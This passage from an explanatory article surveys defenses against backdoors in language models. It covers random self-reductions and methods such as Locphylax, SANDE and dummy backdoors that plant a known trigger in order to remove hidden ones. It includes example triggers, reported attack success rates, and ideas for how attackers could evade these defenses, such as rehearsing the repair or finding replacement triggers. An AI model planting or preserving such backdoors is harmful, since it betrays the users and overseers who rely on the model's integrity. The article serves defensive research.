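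Erata and colleagues built a program that searches for self-reductions by fitting formulas to a function's values at random points. On 80 functions from mathematics and machine learning, it found reductions for 43. A version in which Claude Opus 4.1 suggested new kinds of queries found them for 64. One of the discoveries was the first known reduction for the sigmoid, which neural networks use to turn any number into one between 0 and 1:

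σ(x) = σ(x + r)(1 − σ(r)) / (σ(x + r) + σ(r) − 2σ(x + r)σ(r)).

This kind of algebraic structure is evidently common among standard formulas, but a defender can't necessarily use it. The formal definition requires every query to be uniformly random, while the experiments drew x and r from −10 to 10. The sum x + r can fall outside that range, and its distribution depends on x, which is the same problem that forced Goldwasser and colleagues to sample points along a line. A reduction for the sigmoid can also correct a faulty sigmoid routine without providing a reduction for a network made of sigmoids.

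It is hard to see what a reduction would look like for photographs or prose. A defender would have to work out what is in one picture from the labels of several others, each as unrelated to it as a random photograph. A chatbot would have to answer a request using the answers to questions that individually had nothing to do with it. Linear models for estimating prices or credit scores are closer to what the theorems cover, but their inputs are rarely uniform, and a buyer could often retrain such a simple model cheaply. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether the approach would also work for broader families of functions that are common in real data.

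Without a random self-reduction, a defender has only ordinary input transformations, such as adding noise or correcting typos with a second language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) says that these could stop the particular backdoors it constructs, but that modified attacks could get past them.

More recent theory suggests that extra computation can sometimes help defenders even without self-reduction. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task in which every correct answer is also a harder question. An attacker can feed a fixed model its own answers until it fails, using encryption to hide how hard the final question is. A defender can withstand this attack by computing a new answer after the question arrives, using extra computation roughly equal to the square root of the computation used in training. The task is artificial,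 and the proof needs strong cryptographic assumptions. The result also assumes that the defender trained the model, so it offers no protection against a dishonest vendor.

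## Planting a known backdoor to remove unknown ones

Provable mitigation without detection covers only tasks with a suitable algebraic structure, so someone who suspects a backdoor in a downloaded language model needs another approach. Several recent methods apply a similar reduction to the model's weights instead of its inputs. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, expecting this to remove the hidden backdoor too.

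The method relies on a backdoor being easy to remove once the defender knows its trigger. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on prompts that contained the trigger, paired with correct answers, and the trigger's success rate fell from almost 100% to at most 0.02%. Here, coverage means that removing the planted backdoor also removes any backdoor an attacker could have put there, and preservation means that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

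### Locphylax step by step

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called Locphylax. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean training data, but no information about the trigger, the behavior it sets off or how the attacker planted the backdoor.

First, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean examples mixed with examples that contain one of two new triggers. In one experiment, these were "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and the model learned to answer both with "What can I say". The training minimizes

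L = L_inj + α · L_cluster.

L_inj is the ordinary training loss on all the examples. L_cluster pulls the two planted backdoors together inside the model. It uses the hidden state h, the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes for a prompt. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average hidden states for the two triggers, each triggered prompt adds

‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²,

averaged over the prompts with the same trigger. The factor α is a power of ten that gives both losses about the same size at the start.

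The defender doesn't have the attacker's trigger, so this calculation doesn't include it. But when Lin, Yu and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a poisoned Qwen model, prompts with the attacker's trigger had moved to the same region of the last layer as prompts with the planted triggers. In the middle layers, the three groups followed different paths.

The model's answers changed too. In an example with Llama 3, the attacker's trigger originally made the model add "Aha" before its verdict on a film review. After the known backdoor was planted, the same trigger produced the planted response, "What can I say", instead.

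In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean prompts and on prompts with the planted triggers, all paired with correct answers. Since the attacker's trigger now leads to the planted response, removing that response should correct the model's behavior for all three triggers. In the example, the model went back to answering "Negative".

### What Locphylax removed and what it cost

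The main tests used three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attacks had trained each model to add "Aha" when judging the sentiment of a text that contained a trigger (a certain word, phrase or long passage). Without a defense, the triggers worked between 88% and 100% of the time. The table shows the attacks' average success rate (%) across the three triggers after each defense.

| Defense | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
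|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Distillation from a fine-tuned copy | 60.1 | 55.3 | 89.3 |
| PDB, which also plants a defensive backdoor | 39.9 | 18.1 | 39.0 |
| Fine-Mixing, which blends in clean pretrained weights | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Lin, Yu and colleagues give Locphylax's average, 4.41%, as their main result. It covers only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, on one sentiment task. They also report success rates between 0% and 8.25% after the defense for backdoors planted by editing weights directly or by corrupting the human feedback used in training.

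A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to remove. The attacker had trained Llama 3 to answer harmful requests that followed a certain grammatical pattern, such as opening with an adverb. After Locphylax, this trigger still worked 23.07% of the time. The planted triggers were fixed strings of words, which may be why they matched a grammatical pattern less well.

Lin, Yu and colleagues report that clean accuracy (accuracy on prompts without a trigger) stayed within 0.5% of the original. In the main tests, no model lost more than 0.47 percentage points, but one gained 2.76, which is outside that range.

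Such a gain doesn't mean that removing a backdoor improves a model. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that some defenses based on fine-tuning bring image classifiers to roughly the same accuracy regardless of their starting accuracy, so a model that starts low appears to benefit. They recommend running the same defense on an unpoisoned twin. In one set of tests, seven of eight defenses lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined it.

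Lin, Yu and colleagues report no such twin. Their figures for Mistral fit the warning, since three defenses each raised its average accuracy from 93.5% to about 94.6% or 94.8%. Locphylax probably did little harm on this task, but the comparison can't separate any accuracy lost by removing the backdoor from the effect of further training.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

All these methods assume that an unknown backdoor works inside the model much as the planted one does, or that planting can make the two work alike. The clusters in the last layer are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A model chooses its next token from the last layer's hidden state, so prompts that get the same answer tend to have similar states there. Overwriting the attacker's response could therefore produce the clusters even if the backdoors had little else in common.

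A more convincing test showed that after the planting, the attacker's trigger worked through the same part of the model as the planted ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues disabled attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, one at a time by making each attend equally to all earlier tokens. Before the planting, the attacker's backdoor in Qwen depended most on heads in layer 18, and disabling one of them lowered its success by about 40%. Afterwards, it depended most on layer 4, as the planted backdoors did, and disabling one head there lowered its success by about 94%.

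Separately planted backdoors can also resemble each other without any clustering loss. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger, they calculated the average change it causes in the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute):

Δ = average of [h(x with the trigger) − h(x)].

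They then measured whether the changes for two triggers point in the same direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type. For triggers of different types, such as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style, it was still often 0.6 to 0.8.

Similar answers could again explain part of this. To check, Iwahana and colleagues added an optimized gibberish suffix that got nearly the same harmful answers without a backdoor. The two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix, which suggests that the backdoors have more in common than their output, though the check used only 16 prompts.

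Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether suppressing features shared by known backdoors would also weaken others. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, to find five features shared by at least two of three known backdoors in a Qwen model. They then suppressed each feature in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of a backdoor for dangerous advice by 79%. For a backdoor planted by editing weights, suppressing any one of the five reduced success by at most 42%. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared structure "is not universal".

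### Starting from the attacker's response

In SANDE, the method from *Simulate and Eliminate*, the defender starts with all or part of the attacker's response and searches for an input that produces it, so the method doesn't rely on an independently planted backdoor resembling the attacker's.

This input is a "parrot prompt", a short series of vectors placed before the user's text. The vectors needn't correspond to any words. The defender first freezes the model's weights and adjusts the parrot prompt to maximize the probability of the attacker's response. The defender then freezes the parrot prompt and fine-tunes the model to answer correctly when the prompt is present. If the parrot prompt acts through the same mechanism as the hidden trigger, the fine-tuning also disables the trigger.

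Li, Chen and colleagues tested SANDE on Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models that began their answers with "You are stupid" when a prompt contained "Current year 2023". SANDE cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to at most 0.34%, even when the defender knew only the first token of the triggered response. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the rate above 94%.

Performance dropped more than it did with Locphylax. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by up to 5.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 when the defender knew the real trigger, so the parrot prompt evidently wasn't a perfect copy.

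SANDE also needs someone to have seen the backdoor's effect. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that people will notice at least a fragment of an abnormal response, but if an attacker is saving the backdoor for one occasion, there may be nothing to notice before then. The method also assumes that the attacker's text comes at the start of the answer. A backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into a long program has no fixed opening for the parrot prompt to imitate.

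### When the planted backdoor has a different goal

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger. To protect against a hidden jailbreak, the defender plants a "dummy" backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic". The defender then trains the model to refuse those requests. Each stage used 200 examples, and together they took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

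They applied this to three models that already contained a backdoor triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean style or a sentence structure. The hidden triggers worked between 55% and 93% of the time before the defense and at most 7.1% of the time afterwards. Training Llama on refusals without planting a dummy backdoor left the rate between 24% and 88%, so much of the improvement came from the dummy backdoor.

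The defense mostly failed when the planted and hidden backdoors had different goals. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, and the hidden one was a jailbreak. Removing the planted backdoor lowered the jailbreak's success rate from 79.8% to 61.6% for Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% for Qwen. The rate rose slightly for Mistral, from 82.8% to 83.8%. The insults almost disappeared in all three models, so the removal had worked on the planted backdoor.

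This seems to conflict with Locphylax, whose planted response, "What can I say", differed from every attacker's goal. The difference may be timing. In the test with the insult, the models learned both backdoors in the same training run, so neither could overwrite the other. Locphylax plants its backdoors after the attacker's and uses an extra loss to pull them together. Running both methods on the same models with the same mismatch of goals would show whether overwriting makes up for a missing shared mechanism, but nobody has done this.

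In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically which removals carry over to other backdoors. They used six models, each with eight backdoors in four pairs. The pairs switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lowercase, or replaced it with "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger in 1% of the samples and letting the original text continue after it.

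In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same training without triggers left all the backdoors working, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the suppression. But the two backdoors triggered by fixed sentences still worked after almost any other backdoor was removed, with average success rates near 100%. Even removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other.

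To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how two removals change the model. On prompts with the trigger of backdoor b, let d_b be the average change in a component's activation after the removal of b itself, and d_b′ the change after the removal of another backdoor, b′. Their distance is

Σ |d_b′ − d_b|,

summed over all attention heads and the feed-forward blocks between them. A smaller distance went with a lower success rate for b, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. The relation looked like a threshold, in that b kept working until the distance became small enough and then failed abruptly.

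A defender can't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires removing that backdoor first. All eight triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore odd groups of words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. Iwahana and colleagues' results are stronger on this point, because using a planted nonsense word removed backdoors triggered by style and grammar.

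### Backdoors from pretraining

An attacker can also poison the web text used to pretrain a model, and a backdoor learned over a whole pretraining run might be stored differently in the model from one added in a few minutes of fine-tuning. Li, Chen and colleagues cite pretraining backdoors as a reason for their work, but they planted their own by fine-tuning. The attacks used to test Locphylax and the dummy-backdoor method also came after pretraining.

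Among these studies, only Bouger and colleagues tested real pretraining backdoors. The developers of the Gaperon models had deliberately included triggers for French and German in the pretraining data, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors later. Removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lowercase backdoor, one of the six added later, reduced the success of both language backdoors.

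That last result comes closest to what a defender would need, but it covers only one kind of pretraining backdoor. The researchers propose planting controlled backdoors and then removing them as a kind of vaccination, either during pretraining or in a finished model. They did not test this as a defense against an attacker's backdoor.

### An attacker who keeps the backdoor separate

An attacker who knows about these defenses could train a backdoor to use different parts of the model from those a planted backdoor is likely to use. None of the four studies that remove a backdoor through a planted or simulated trigger tested this. Lin, Yu and colleagues did try what they call an adaptive attack, in which the model first refuses and then gives the harmful answer. With Locphylax, the attack succeeded in none of 26 test cases, though its true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. But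 this attack only delays the harmful text and doesn't try to make the backdoor use different parts of the model from the planted ones.

Iwahana and colleagues consider such an attack difficult because the defender plants the dummy backdoor after the attacker has handed over the model. But the attacker could still rehearse Locphylax by planting and removing various backdoors in copies of the model. *GARD* (2026) tested a similar attack on a different kind of defense, a method for cleaning models that match pictures with text. The attacker regularly applied the cleaning procedure to a copy of the model during training and adjusted the backdoor so that it would still work in the cleaned copy. *GARD* reports that its defense withstood this attack.

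*Plato's Form* (2026) goes further in this direction. It compares clean and backdoored versions of models to learn what backdoors have in common, then suppresses the matching components in a suspect model. It reports good results in adaptive settings, but because it removes components directly, those results don't show how well planting a backdoor and retraining would work in those settings.

A thorough test would also need to try triggers other than the attacker's original one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) showed that very different patterns can activate the same backdoor, and that defenses which neutralize the original trigger often leave the backdoor in place. The low attack success rates for Locphylax, SANDE and the dummy-backdoor method were all measured with the attacker's original triggers. An attacker who still has the model's weights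 from before the repair could search for a replacement trigger.
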